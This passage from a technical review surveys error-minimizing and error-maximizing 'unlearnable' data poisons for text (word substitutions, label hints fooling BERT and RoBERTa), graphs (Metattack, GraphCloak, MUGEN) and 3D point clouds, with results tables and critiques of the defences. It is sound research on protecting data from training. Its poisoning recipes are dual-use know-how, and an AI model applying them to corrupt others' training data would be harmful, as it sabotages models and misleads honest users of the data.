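| Dataset | Average length in words | One word as a share of the text | Similarity filter | Texts altered by the search |
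|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 19 | 5.3% | yes | full training set |
| AG-News | 43 | 2.3% | no | 3,200 articles |
| SQuAD | over 100 | under 1% | no | 1,000 question–answer pairs |

Li and colleagues dropped the filter for AG-News and SQuAD because it made the search too slow. They argue that changing one word is unlikely to change the meaning of a longer text. This is reasonable for most words, but not for "not" or a name. They did not ask readers to check this. For SQuAD, they also barred changes inside the answer.

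The small shares in the table are not comparable to an image poison's alteration of every pixel, because readers notice when a word is out of place, and "commander-in-chief" is obvious at 5% or at 1%.

Even on these reduced datasets, the search for one set of substitutions took about four hours for AG-News and more than ten for SQuAD on one graphics card. In *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection*, Java, Shahid and Agarwal (2024) criticize the method for needing this much computation and for requiring a model's parameters, and point out that replacing words can lose information.

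### The untrained network did best

For the two classification tasks, the surrogate was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, with about 3.8 million parameters. For SQuAD it was BiDAF, a question-answering network built on LSTMs, with about 2.5 million parameters. The program computed a new set of substitutions every 30 training steps (every 10 for SQuAD) and ended when accuracy on clean test data stopped rising. This produced two or three sets per dataset, the first computed from a network with random parameters. Li and colleagues then altered the training data with each set in turn and trained a new network on it.

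The first set prevented learning on all three datasets. On SST2 and AG-News it worked better than the last set, which the full procedure is meant to produce. The results are curves of test scores during training, without exact final accuracies, so they can't be compared numerically with CIFAR-10. But the order of the sets is clear enough to suggest that text needs only one pass over an untrained network, without alternating between the surrogate and the perturbations.

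The substituted words explain why. In AG-News, the search had in effect given each class a few words of its own, usually near the end of the text. No two classes in the first set shared a replacement word. Five words accounted for 99% of the substitutions in world news, 96% in sports, 91% in business and 100% in science and technology. In SQuAD, five words accounted for 98% of the substitutions, and each change fell within one word of the answer.

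An untrained network is probably good at finding such codes because it has learned nothing about content. Its gradient depends mainly on the label, so the same few words get the lowest score in every text of a class. Once a network has started to learn content, the best word varies more from text to text. On SST2, the overlap between positive and negative replacement words rose from 0 in the first set to 0.36 in the second (1 means identical vocabularies).

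This also explains why the loss fell so little. A code word has little effect on an untrained network when it first appears. It becomes a shortcut because it appears repeatedly with the same label, and the network soon learns the connection. The similarity filter reduces this repetition because each replacement must suit the original word, which spreads the substitutions over more words. In SST2, the only dataset with the filter, the top five words accounted for only 60% of the changes in negative reviews and 87% in positive ones.

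### Label hints and answer hints

If a few code words are enough, the protector can choose them by hand. Li and colleagues use the term "label hint" for a symbol that marks a text's class, and "answer hint" for a symbol placed around the answer in a passage. In one version for film reviews, "!" replaces the final full stop of every positive review and "@" that of every negative one. The method needs no surrogate model or gradients, and anyone can mark a single post before publishing it. Huang and colleagues did something similar with images, using one fixed noise pattern per class.

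The answer hint extends the idea from classification to question answering. Questions about a passage, like sentences in speech recognition, have no fixed classes, but the correct output is a pair of positions in the passage, and a symbol can mark a position. A model trained on marked passages can find every answer from the symbols, without using the question.

The hints were tested on stronger models than the ones used in the search. BERT, with 110 million parameters, classified the reviews, and RoBERTa, with 125 million, answered the questions. Although both were pretrained on large collections of text, the hints still kept them from learning their tasks from the altered data. For reviews, it made no difference whether the symbol was at the beginning, middle or end. These tests did not measure how the searched substitutions affect pretrained models. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, those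 substitutions lowered a large language model's score by only 1.9 points on average.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues inserted the symbol "a" into only the "World" articles of AG-News, leaving the other three classes unchanged. After training on this data, BERT correctly classified 1.5% of the clean World articles and 93% of those in the other classes.

The first figure is far below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests the model had learned that an article without the mark belongs to some other class. As with the protected faces in the 2021 experiments, its internal features may still separate world news from sport quite well despite the low accuracy.

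### How the training signal disappears

Li and colleagues explain the marks' effect through the gradient. A network learns easy features first, and the easiest feature in the altered data is the mark $b$. Once the network predicts the label from the mark with near certainty, $P(y\mid b)\approx 1$, the loss on every marked text is close to zero, whatever else the text contains, so little gradient remains for learning other features.

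In a standard classifier, the gradient of the loss with respect to the output score of class $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial z_k}=p_k-\mathbb{1}[k=y]$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the network gives to class $k$ and the last term is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With two classes and a probability of 0.5 for the right one, the gradients are −0.5 and +0.5. At a probability of 0.999 they are −0.001 and +0.001. All the parameter updates depend on these numbers, so they shrink along with them.

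Li and colleagues found that BERT's gradients on marked reviews nearly vanished after about 250 training steps. For an LSTM trained from scratch with the first set of substitutions, the gradients were almost zero from the start. BERT may take longer because it has to overcome what it learned in pretraining.

The account is convincing but incomplete, because gradients become small whenever a network fits its training set, whether or not the data is poisoned. The important difference here is that they vanish before the network has learned the content, and the evidence is that test accuracy did not improve. The claim that no information leaks from the texts is too strong, since BERT received real updates for 250 steps and some of what it learned then may have come from the words.

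### With some clean text in the mix

The gradient account also predicts that when only some of the texts carry a mark, those texts should add nothing to training. Their loss soon vanishes, while the clean texts, which offer no shortcut, continue to drive the updates.

To test this, Li and colleagues marked a random share of the training data and measured how much the score changed when they added the marked texts to the clean remainder. For comparison, they also measured the change when they added the same texts without marks. The table gives the changes in points.

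| Dataset | Share marked | Marked texts added | Same texts added unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 95% | +1 | +6 |
| SST2 | 90% | +1 | +4 |
| SST2 | 80% | 0 | +2 |
| SQuAD | 80% | −9 | +12 |

The prediction holds on SST2. The model performed about as well as if the marked reviews had been left out of training, so they were nearly useless but not harmful. It scored five points lower than with clean data when 95% of the reviews were marked, and two points lower when 80% were. This matches the CIFAR-10 results when only part of the data was marked.

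SQuAD is the exception, because adding the marked passages left the model nine points below its score when trained on only the clean fifth of the data. This may be because finding an answer is harder to learn than classifying sentiment, so the clean fifth was not enough to teach the model to stop relying on the marks. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) found something similar with naturally occurring shortcuts. Pretrained models overcame them by learning from the few training examples that broke the pattern, and scored close to chance when those examples were removed. Harder patterns needed more such examples.

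A model that learns a strong shortcut can still classify clean text accurately if it also learns to use the rest of the text. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) tied actors' names to good or bad reviews in only 0.3% of a training set, and the resulting classifier learned to use both the names and the rest of the review. It averaged 77% accuracy on reviews with their original names. When a negative review mentioned an actor linked with good reviews, accuracy fell from 69.91% to 33.43%.

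*Make Text Unlearnable* states in its abstract that the hints work even if only a small proportion of users adopt them, but the lowest coverage tested was 80%. A few posts would plausibly contribute little to a model whether or not they were marked, so the trainer would hardly notice the difference.

### Stripping the marks

A trainer who sees thousands of negative reviews ending in "@" can restore the originals with one line of code that replaces the symbol with a full stop. Finding the mark is not much harder, because the trainer has the labels and can count which characters or words occur almost only in one class. The same check would also find the five code words per class in AG-News. A mark such as the letter "a" is less conspicuous because it is also a word, but deleting every "a" would barely affect a topic classifier's accuracy.

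Li and colleagues discuss this as a limitation but argue that most methods for removing bias from language models would not catch the hints. Some of these methods remove one known concept, such as gender, from the embeddings. Others need a guess about the bias in advance, and discard biased examples instead of finding the symbol responsible. Li and colleagues expect later work to develop more complicated patterns.

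This is a fair point about automatic debiasing, but it does not answer the simpler objection that a trainer who has spotted the symbol can remove it without a debiasing method. The paper does not test removing the marks before training. Zhao and colleagues later tested punctuation removal, but only on their own rewritten texts. Until someone tests this, it is safest to assume that label hints protect text only from trainers who do not look at it.

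The hints have other practical problems. Users have to agree on a symbol for each class and guess which classes the trainer will use, since a symbol that marks sentiment gives no shortcut to a model that predicts age. For question answering, the owner of a passage would need to know the questions. The hints also make public the labels they are supposed to hide, because anyone who learns the code can read a user's opinion from the last character of a post. The trained model can do the same as long as the user keeps marking posts.

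### Raising the loss instead

Li and colleagues tested only error-minimizing poisons. No one seems to have published a test of an error-maximizing poison on LSTM- or BERT-type classifiers, although researchers have since tried one on large language models fine-tuned for classification, with mixed results.

The search would be easy to reverse, since *HotFlip* already looks for the swap that raises the loss. However, *HotFlip* proposes training on such examples to make a classifier more robust, and reports that this can also improve accuracy on clean text. This does not contradict the image results of Fowl and colleagues, because they computed their perturbations once and applied them to every training image, whereas adversarial training normally updates the examples as the model changes.

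The error-maximizing poison may suit text less well because it works by adding features of another class. In a picture these features are faint and hard to see, but in text they are words that people read. To make a positive review look negative to a classifier, the protector would have to add a word like "dull", and the review's other words would still indicate the right label. An error-minimizing mark, by contrast, can be a meaningless symbol.

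## Graphs, 2023–2026

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as atoms joined by bonds or papers joined by citations. A graph neural network (GNN) starts with a list of features for each node, such as atom type, and repeatedly combines each node's list with those of its neighbours. After two or three rounds, a node's list also reflects its surroundings. In node classification, the data is usually one large graph with labels on some nodes, and the network predicts the rest. In graph classification, the data is a collection of small graphs with one label each, and the network pools the lists of all the nodes in a graph to predict its label. Graph classification is closer to image classification because the protector can alter one example without touching the others.

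An edge either exists or doesn't, so, as with words, a gradient can only suggest which change to make.

### Raising the loss on a citation graph

Researchers poisoned graphs before they made the image poisons of 2021. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, introduced Metattack, which rewires a graph so that a network trained on it misclassifies as many nodes as possible. They were studying sabotage, not privacy, but they solved a problem very like the protector's:

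$$\max_{\hat A}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\hat A)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(\hat A)\big)$$

Here $\hat A$ is the altered adjacency matrix, with a 1 for each pair of nodes joined by an edge and a 0 for every other pair. Metattack raises the loss that a model will have after training on the altered graph, whereas the error-maximizing method for images raises the loss of a fixed, already trained model.

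Zügner and Günnemann treat the graph's edges as parameters. They train a surrogate model for 100 steps, then backpropagate the final loss through those steps to every entry in the adjacency matrix. They flip the entry with the most promising gradient, which adds or deletes an edge, and train a new surrogate before choosing the next. Most nodes have no known label, so the best version of the attack uses a model's predicted labels for them.

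The budget is a percentage of the edges already in the graph. Cora-ML, a citation graph, has 2,810 papers in seven classes and 7,981 edges, so 5% is 399 edges. The program may not cut a node off completely, and it has to keep the distribution of node degrees (edges per node) nearly unchanged. The error of a graph convolutional network (GCN), a standard GNN, rose from 16.6% to 17.0% with 1% of the edges changed, 24.5% with 5% and 34.5% with 10%. About 80% of the changes added edges, mostly between papers of different classes.

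Taking the gradient through training matters a great deal. Zügner and Günnemann also tried a version that needs less compute and is close to the image recipe. It takes the gradient at the end of training and ignores how the edges affected the parameters. At the same 5% budget, it raised the error only to 17.2%. A crude baseline that randomly adds edges between classes and deletes edges within them raised it to 18.0%, although this baseline uses the true labels of all nodes.

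These tests use the altered graph, since the unlabelled nodes are part of it, so a high error could mean only that the network performs badly on an altered graph. Another experiment largely rules this out. With 25% of the edges changed, a network trained on the clean graph scored 83% on the altered graph and 85% on the clean one, while a network trained on the altered graph scored only about 50% even on the clean graph. Most of the damage therefore happens during training, as it does with unlearnable images.

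However, a trainer can ignore the edges and learn from the papers' own features, which Metattack leaves intact. On Citeseer, another citation graph, changing 5% of the edges with Metattack made two kinds of GNN perform worse than a simple classifier that used only those features.

### Edges that lower the loss

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearnable Graph*, extended error minimization to graph classification. Their method, Error-Minimizing Structural Poisoning, keeps Huang and colleagues' min-min problem but replaces pixel changes with edge changes.

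For each graph, the program computes the gradient of the surrogate's loss with respect to every entry $a_{uv}$ of the adjacency matrix, including entries for edges that don't exist. It then selects the $c$ node pairs whose gradients have the largest absolute values, where $c$ is the number of changes the budget allows.

To lower the loss, the program adds a missing edge where the gradient is negative and deletes an existing edge where it is positive.

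A program that follows this published rule could change far fewer edges than the budget allows. Suppose that $c$ is 2 and the gradients are −0.5 for an existing edge, −0.4 for a missing edge and +0.3 for another existing edge. The rule selects the first two pairs. The first edge already exists, so the program only adds the second and skips deleting the third, which would have helped.

Liu, Fan and colleagues report their main result on COLLAB, a set of 5,000 collaboration networks in three classes. Changing at most 5% of the potential edges reduced accuracy from 77.33% to 42.47%. If chance is one third, that is about 79% of the possible drop to chance accuracy, close to the 88% that error-minimizing perturbations achieved on CIFAR-10. The same team later reported much weaker effects.

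### What an edge budget allows

A budget of 5% can mean 5% of the edges a graph has or 5% of the edges it could have. A graph with $n$ nodes has $n(n-1)/2$ possible edges. Cora-ML has 3.9 million possible edges, and 5% of them is about 197,000, or 25 times as many edges as the graph contains. For this reason, *Unlearnable Graph* limits both percentages.

The follow-up is by Liu, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *GRAPHCLOAK*, who give the limit as a formula. For a graph with $E$ edges and $V$ nodes, the number of changes is at most

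$$c=\big\lfloor\min(E/10,\ 0.05\,V^2)\big\rfloor$$

The table applies the different budgets to a MUTAG molecule and a COLLAB graph, each with the average numbers of nodes and edges for its dataset. MUTAG contains 188 compounds in two classes. *GraphCloak* lists 9.9 edges for the average MUTAG molecule, which can't be right because 18 connected atoms need at least 17 bonds. The count was probably halved by mistake, so the table uses 19.8.

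| | MUTAG molecule | COLLAB graph |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 18 | 74 |
| Possible edges | 153 | 2,701 |
| Existing edges | 19.8 | 2,412 |
| 5% of possible edges | 7 | 135 |
| 5% of existing edges | 1 | 120 |
| GraphCloak's limit | 1 | 241 |

For the COLLAB graph, 5% of the possible edges is almost the same as 5% of the existing edges, because nearly every possible edge exists. COLLAB graphs vary widely, though, and in a typical one about half of the possible edges exist, so the first budget is about twice the second. For the molecule, 5% of the possible edges would allow changes to seven bonds, more than a third of the total. The $E/10$ term in GraphCloak's formula lowers this limit to a single bond.

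The limit therefore protects sparse graphs from heavy damage, but it also leaves very little room for a pattern. An image poison can adjust every pixel slightly, while a poison for a molecule of this size can make only one change, which must have the same effect on the network in every molecule of a class.

### Three poisons compared

GraphCloak includes the edge method and adds two others. Error-minimizing feature poisoning changes the types of some nodes but not the edges. It treats the types as continuous values, adjusts them by gradient steps to lower the loss, and then samples a single type for each node. Subgraph injection needs no surrogate. For each class, the protector generates one small random graph and substitutes it for some nodes in every graph of that class. This is like adding a fixed noise pattern to each class of images, or ending every positive review with the same symbol.

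Liu, Fan and colleagues compared these with random edge changes and with an error-maximizing version that reverses the direction of each edge change. The table gives the clean test accuracy of a GCN in percent.

| Training data | MUTAG | PROTEINS | IMDB-BINARY | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 83.33 | 71.45 | 78.33 | 84.73 |
| Random edge changes | 84.21 | 68.76 | 73.00 | 79.23 |
| Error-maximizing edges | 34.21 | 70.10 | 72.17 | 79.63 |
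| Error-minimizing edges | 80.70 | 66.67 | 69.67 | 77.50 |
| Error-minimizing features | 83.33 | 68.91 | 68.50 | 66.90 |
| Injected subgraph | 35.96 | 40.96 | 61.83 | 61.60 |

Error-minimizing edges did little more damage than random ones. Across four networks and six datasets, they gave lower accuracy than random changes in 15 of the 24 pairings, and in 12 of those 15 the difference was under four points. But on images, optimized noise did far more damage than random noise.

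These figures are also hard to reconcile with the earlier result on COLLAB. None of the four networks ended near 42.47%. The closest was GraphSAGE, another common GNN, which fell from 77.83% to 63.00% with error-minimizing edges and to 65.73% with random ones. A smaller budget is unlikely to be the reason, since GraphCloak's formula allows 241 changes in an average COLLAB graph. But the average number of edges per graph fell by only one or two, perhaps because additions and deletions cancelled out or because the program changed very few edges, which the selection rule permits. Until someone explains the difference, the later and more detailed figures are the better guide.

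Changing features worked better on the social-network datasets. GraphSAGE's accuracy on COLLAB fell to 30.07%, below the one third expected from guessing among its three classes. This is the strongest result for an optimized poison in *GraphCloak*. On MUTAG, the same method had no effect on three models or slightly improved their accuracy.

The low error-maximizing score on MUTAG, 34.21%, may mean little. The scores fit a test set of 38 molecules, and 34.21% is exactly 13 of 38. All three runs gave this figure, so the network probably put every molecule into the smaller class. This is a real failure, but only two of the four networks showed it. A GIN, a GNN that adds up neighbours' features instead of averaging them, still scored 79.82%. On the other datasets, error-maximizing edges were mostly about as harmful as random ones.

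The results on ENZYMES, which has six classes, are even less informative. A GCN trained on clean data reached only 22.50% accuracy, compared with 16.7% for random guessing, so there was hardly any learning for a poison to prevent.

Subgraph injection was the most effective method overall, but it probably used a much larger budget. GraphCloak counts replacing $n$ nodes as up to $n(n-1)+2n$ changes, and Liu, Fan and colleagues appear to have used five nodes throughout, which gives up to 30 changes. That is well within the limit for COLLAB. For an average MUTAG molecule, however, the limit is 1 change, and five nodes are more than a quarter of the atoms.

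### Getting past inspection

People rarely look at graphs one by one, so Liu, Fan and colleagues define stealth mainly by automatic checks. The average number of edges changed by less than 5% on PROTEINS and IMDB-BINARY, the two datasets for which they discuss it. They also ran seven anomaly detectors on the altered IMDB-BINARY graphs. Some scores rose and others fell. Feature poisoning lowered several of them, making the altered graphs look more normal than the originals.

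On the molecule dataset MUTAG, however, injecting subgraphs raised the score of one detector, DOMINANT, by 38% to 170%. Such a rise is unsurprising if the method replaced five atoms out of 18. The tests also assess each graph separately, without its label. A trainer has the labels and could search for a small subgraph that appears in nearly every graph of one class and in no graphs of other classes, much as one could count the symbols used to mark text. Liu, Fan and colleagues did not test such a search.

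### Networks the protector did not expect

The results so far assume that the protector knows which network the trainer will use. When Liu, Fan and colleagues made perturbations with a GCN and trained a GIN on the perturbed graphs, the optimized poisons lost most of their small advantage over random changes. On IMDB-BINARY, the GIN scored 72.67% after clean training, 69.50% with error-minimizing edges, 69.17% with error-minimizing features and 68.00% with random edge changes. On IMDB-MULTI, a similar dataset with three classes, both optimized poisons lowered accuracy more than random changes did, but only by two or three points. Injected subgraphs lowered accuracy there from 51.25% to 37.44%.

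No surrogate model was reliably the best choice for graphs. On images, by contrast, perturbations made with ResNet-18 transferred well to quite different networks. A class-wise pattern has the advantage here because it doesn't depend on any network's gradients.

Liu, Fan and colleagues also suggest that the data stays useful for other purposes. They altered molecules from Tox21, a collection of toxicity tests, to hide the result of one test, and trained networks to predict another. Injected subgraphs cut a GCN's accuracy on the protected test from 76.00% to 37.00%, and on the other from 62.33% to 53.00%. But the second task has two roughly balanced classes, so guessing scores about 50%, and the network lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

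### One release for several tasks

The owner of a graph may not know which task a trainer will use it for. In *MUGEN*, Liu, Zhao and Liu (2026) try to cover three tasks with a single altered dataset: graph classification, node classification and link prediction (predicting whether two nodes share an edge).

MUGEN changes only the features of nodes and keeps all edges and labels. The surrogate is one GNN with a separate output layer for each task. The program alternates between training it and adjusting the features, as in the original image method, but the adjustments lower a combined loss. Part of this is the ordinary error-minimizing loss, which is optional. The main part measures how well the examples of each class separate from those of the others:

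$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sep}}=\frac{1}{C(C-1)}\sum_{c\neq c'}\frac{s_c+s_{c'}}{\|\mu_c-\mu_{c'}\|_2}$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes, the vector $\mu_c$ is the centre of class $c$, and $s_c$ is the average distance of its members from that centre. The loss is low when each class forms a tight cluster far from the rest, either in the surrogate's internal features or in the perturbations themselves. This is consistent with Yu and colleagues' finding that well-separated clusters of random noise were enough to make a poison for images.

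Each continuous feature value may change by up to 0.2 standard deviations. For node types, the limit is GraphCloak's formula, which allows one changed atom in an average MUTAG molecule if the program counts each bond once. GraphCloak samples definite atom types from continuous values. When Liu, Zhao and Liu did this on MUTAG, 49.4% of the updates raised the loss they were supposed to lower. MUGEN avoids this by using the gradient only to rank possible changes, as in *HotFlip*. It then computes the actual loss for the best candidates and keeps a change only if the loss falls.

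The table gives results for a GCN when the surrogate was also a GCN. Graph and node scores are F1, which combines the share of predictions of a class that are correct with the share of the class's members found. Link scores are the area under the curve (AUC), where random guessing gives 0.5. A perfect score is 1 on both measures.

| Task | Dataset | Clean | Random changes | MUGEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
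| Graphs | MUTAG | 0.883 | 0.774 | 0.660 |
| Graphs | ENZYMES | 0.512 | 0.532 | 0.225 |
| Graphs | PROTEINS | 0.675 | 0.677 | 0.510 |
| Nodes | ENZYMES | 0.723 | 0.722 | 0.705 |
| Nodes | PROTEINS | 0.657 | 0.653 | 0.629 |
| Nodes | Cora | 0.864 | 0.856 | 0.808 |
| Nodes | PubMed | 0.901 | 0.896 | 0.661 |
| Links | Cora | 0.835 | 0.833 | 0.756 |

This is the clearest evidence that an optimized poison can work on whole graphs at a modest budget. The score on ENZYMES falls nearly to chance, while random changes of similar size do no harm there. The clean scores are also high enough to make a drop meaningful. The poison also transfers to other networks. Perturbations made with a GCN lowered GraphSAGE's score on ENZYMES from 0.705 to 0.184.

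Node classification and link prediction are much less well protected. A network trained on the altered ENZYMES graphs still labels their nodes almost as well as one trained on the originals. On PubMed, a citation graph with 19,717 papers, link prediction scores fell by at most 0.022 for each of the four networks when the surrogate was of the same type. This may be partly because a network can learn from each node's neighbours and features, and because link prediction depends largely on the edges, which MUGEN leaves intact. In MUGEN's current form, a single release makes the data hard to use for graph classification and somewhat less useful for the other two tasks.

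The separation loss can also help one task while hurting the other. On PROTEINS, a GCN's graph-classification accuracy rose by 0.009 with the error-minimizing loss alone, but fell by 0.161 when the separation loss was added. For GraphSAGE, however, adding the separation loss weakened the protection of nodes, with node-classification accuracy falling by 0.140 instead of 0.336.

Liu, Zhao and Liu compared MUGEN's changes to node features with GraphCloak's changes to edges. On ENZYMES, with a GCN as both surrogate and target, altering features lowered graph-classification accuracy by 30 points, while altering edges had no effect. The comparison favours features because MUGEN can adjust every node of an ENZYMES graph slightly, while the edge method can change only a few edges. The poison works better on graphs with continuous features because they are more like images.

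### Whether it is still the same molecule

The 8/255 limit for images is based on the assumption that a small change doesn't alter the content. Nobody has a similar rule for graphs. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) points out that people can't easily tell whether a change to a graph is imperceptible, and that counting the changed edges is not enough.

Changing even one edge in a molecular graph is often too large a change. Deleting a bond can open a ring or split the compound in two, and adding one can give a carbon atom more bonds than it can form. *Analyzing Data-Centric Properties for Graph Contrastive Learning* (2022) notes that a single edge change can completely alter a molecule's properties, and *GraphVICRegHSIC* (2021) gives this as the reason random edge changes harmed learning on MUTAG. MUGEN's feature changes have the same problem, because turning one atom into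 another element also makes a different compound. Random atom changes alone lowered the GCN's score on MUTAG by 0.109, about half of MUGEN's total effect.

The label then describes a compound that is no longer in the data. If the original compound was tested for whether it causes mutations, the altered one might give the opposite result. Some of the accuracy lost on molecules may therefore come from wrong labels rather than a learned shortcut. Honest users also receive incorrect chemical data. The change may be hard to see in a drawing of the molecule, but "imperceptible" has little meaning for data whose users depend on every bond.

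Edge changes do less harm in social networks than in molecules. In *Graph Contrastive Learning with Augmentations* (2020), randomly changing edges during training improved results on COLLAB, a set of collaboration networks, and larger changes improved them more, but any amount of change hurt results on NCI1, a set of molecules. The labels in COLLAB are research fields, and one missing collaboration rarely changes a group's field.

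Outside chemistry too, a few changes to a graph can alter a node's class. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) generated artificial graphs from known probabilities so that they could compute a node's most likely class before and after a change. For most nodes, the usual budgets allowed many changes that altered this class. Most nodes have few edges, so a handful of changes can replace a node's whole neighbourhood. Preserving the degree distribution, as Metattack does, doesn't prevent this. Gosch and colleagues note that repeatedly swapping the ends of two edges can rewire an entire graph without changing any node's degree.

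### Removing the changes and mixing in clean graphs

Metattack tends to connect papers that have little in common, so a trainer can defend against it by deleting edges between nodes with dissimilar features before training. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* tested this kind of pruning. The table gives accuracy (%) for different shares of changed edges.

| Graph and training | 0% | 5% | 10% | 25% |
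|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, ordinary | 83.10 | 76.69 | 65.58 | 38.44 |
| Cora, pruned | 82.39 | 81.02 | 77.28 | 64.56 |
| Citeseer, ordinary | 74.53 | 72.59 | 63.96 | 44.32 |
| Citeseer, pruned | 74.82 | 73.60 | 73.50 | 72.53 |

Pruning barely reduces accuracy on clean data and recovers most of the accuracy lost to an attack, at least when the attack budget is small. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) showed in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* that such results are too optimistic when the attacker knows about the defence. For instance, an attacker can add only edges that the filter will let through. The researchers designed attacks for seven popular defences, including pruning. All seven lost much of their reported benefit, and some did worse than an ordinary GCN.

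That finding is less useful to a protector than to a saboteur. Mujkanovic and colleagues designed their attacks with full knowledge of the defence, but a protector has to release the data before the trainer chooses one. A protector could prepare for a well-known defence such as pruning by similarity, but not for every filter a trainer might try.

There is less evidence about the error-minimizing poisons. Liu, Fan and colleagues tested GraphCloak on a network that replaces the averaging of neighbours with a "soft median", which gives less weight to unusual ones, but they did not test pruning. The results were mixed. On PROTEINS, this network's accuracy was 72.07% with feature poisoning, above its 64.00% on clean data, but only 38.15% with injected subgraphs. For MUGEN, Liu, Zhao and Liu randomly dropped edges or hid features during training on PROTEINS, and also tried adversarial training.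 None of these restored performance to the clean level, though dropping edges at random is a weak test of MUGEN because its poison lies entirely in the features.

Adversarial training on GraphCloak's MUTAG data gave results too erratic to interpret. It cut GraphSAGE's accuracy on clean data from 79.82% to 34.21%. With injected subgraphs, it raised a GIN's accuracy from 35.96% to 65.79%. This may not be a real recovery, because 65.79% is 25 of 38 molecules, the score a network would get by putting every molecule into the larger class.

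When Liu, Fan and colleagues left some of the training graphs unaltered, accuracy rose sharply, as it does with images. Injected subgraphs remained the most effective. With 80% of IMDB-BINARY altered, accuracy was 63.17%, close to the 61.83% for full coverage and far below the clean 78.33%. On CIFAR-10, a model trained with the same coverage reached 86.85%. The difference may be due to the amount of clean data left, which is 10,000 images for CIFAR-10 but at most 200 graphs for IMDB-BINARY. Liu, Fan and colleagues did not report the accuracy of a network trained on the clean graphs alone, so it is unclear whether the altered graphs lowered accuracy or just failed to improve it.

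## Three-dimensional point clouds, 2024

A point cloud is a list of points, each with three coordinates, that trace the surface of an object or scene. Laser scanners on self-driving cars, face scanners and some medical scanners produce point clouds. Coordinates are continuous and many tasks have class labels, so the image methods should be easier to apply here than to text or graphs.

Small changes are harder to hide in a point cloud than in an image. A pixel stays in its place in the grid when its colour changes, but a point with altered coordinates leaves the surface and shows up as a stray dot, which standard cleaning software removes. Points also have no fixed order, so the 17th point of one chair has no particular relation to the 17th point of another. A protector therefore can't add one fixed noise pattern to every chair the way Huang and colleagues added one to the images of a class.

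### Moving points one at a time

In *Toward Availability Attacks in 3D Point Clouds*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) applied both error-minimizing and error-maximizing poisons to point clouds. They scaled each cloud to fit between −1 and 1 and let each coordinate change by up to 0.08, or 4% of the range, slightly more than the usual 3% for images. The datasets were ModelNet40, which has computer-designed objects in 40 classes, including 9,843 training objects, and ScanObjectNN, which has real scans in 15 classes. The networks were PointNet and DGCNN, both common for point clouds. The table gives percent accuracy on clean test data.

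| Training data | ModelNet40, PointNet | ModelNet40, DGCNN | ScanObjectNN, PointNet | ScanObjectNN, DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.70 | 92.64 | 74.87 | 81.07 |
| Error-minimizing | 82.98 | 80.72 | 63.68 | 46.82 |
| Error-maximizing | 69.37 | 78.04 | 49.91 | 32.01 |
| Error-maximizing, class-targeted | 61.95 | 57.45 | 49.74 | 26.68 |
| Error-minimizing with distance penalty | 86.22 | 85.21 | 69.71 | 65.23 |
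| Feature collision | 27.67 | 32.46 | 33.21 | 23.41 |

On ModelNet40, error-minimizing noise moved PointNet's accuracy only 9% of the way to chance, compared with 88% on CIFAR-10. Error-maximizing noise worked better, especially when class-targeted, but the networks still classified more than half of the ModelNet40 objects correctly. Both kinds of noise also left visible stray points.

A better measure of visible change is the Chamfer distance. For each point in one cloud, it takes the squared distance to the nearest point in the other, and averages these in both directions:

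$$D(x,x')=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{p\in x}\min_{q\in x'}\|p-q\|^2+\frac{1}{n'}\sum_{q\in x'}\min_{p\in x}\|q-p\|^2$$

Here $n$ and $n'$ are the numbers of points in the two clouds. It is hard to impose a strict limit on this distance during optimization, so researchers usually add it to the loss as a penalty with a weight $\beta$. Zhu and colleagues proved that the penalty makes error-minimizing noise shrink to almost nothing. At the optimum, the average distance can't exceed

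$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}-\min_{\theta,\delta}\mathcal{L}_{\text{altered}}\Big)$$

A network can fit the clean objects almost perfectly, so both losses and the difference between them are close to zero. Error-minimizing noise then has almost no loss left to remove, while every displacement still adds to the penalty. Error-maximizing noise also weakens, because once the surrogate misclassifies an object, the optimizer mainly reduces the distance.

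The solution, feature collision, trains the surrogate to classify but optimizes the noise to make the surrogate's features similar within a class and different between classes. Ordinary training does not do this by itself, so optimizing the noise can always improve its objective. MUGEN later used a similar separation loss on graphs. Feature collision cut PointNet's accuracy to 27.67% at less than a third of the Chamfer distance of plain error-minimizing noise. On 100 computer-generated faces, it cut accuracy from 98.1% to 11.0%.

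However, the poison is fragile. A defence that rebuilds each object's surface before training raised PointNet's accuracy to 75.73%, compared with 87.12% for clean data treated the same way. Leaving 1% of the training objects (two or three per class) unaltered raised accuracy to 65.24%.

### One rotation and one size for each class

A protector can avoid stray points by moving the whole object. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PointAPA*, rotated all training objects of a class by the same amount, which lowered accuracy by between 40.6 and 73.1 points. A follow-up from the same group, *Unlearnable 3D Point Clouds* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), adds a change of size. Every point $x$ of an object in class $c$ moves to

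$$x'=\lambda_c R_c\,x$$

where $R_c$ is the rotation matrix for the class and $\lambda_c$ is its scale factor. As with PosCUDA's class-dependent filters for sound, this needs no surrogate model or gradients.

To choose the rotations, the program draws $\lceil\sqrt[3]{N}\rceil$ random angles for each of the three axes, where $N$ is the number of classes, so that there is at least one combination per class. The angles range from 0 to 15° for two axes and from 0 to 120° for the vertical one. For 40 classes, the program draws four angles per axis and picks 40 of the 64 combinations at random. Each class also gets a random scale factor between 0.6 and 0.8.

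The protector can add shear, which slants the object, and twisting, which rotates each level by a different amount. Wang and colleagues rejected tapering because it can flatten an object completely, reflection because there are only three reflections to share among the classes, and shifts in position because ordinary preprocessing easily cancels them.

### A two-dimensional example

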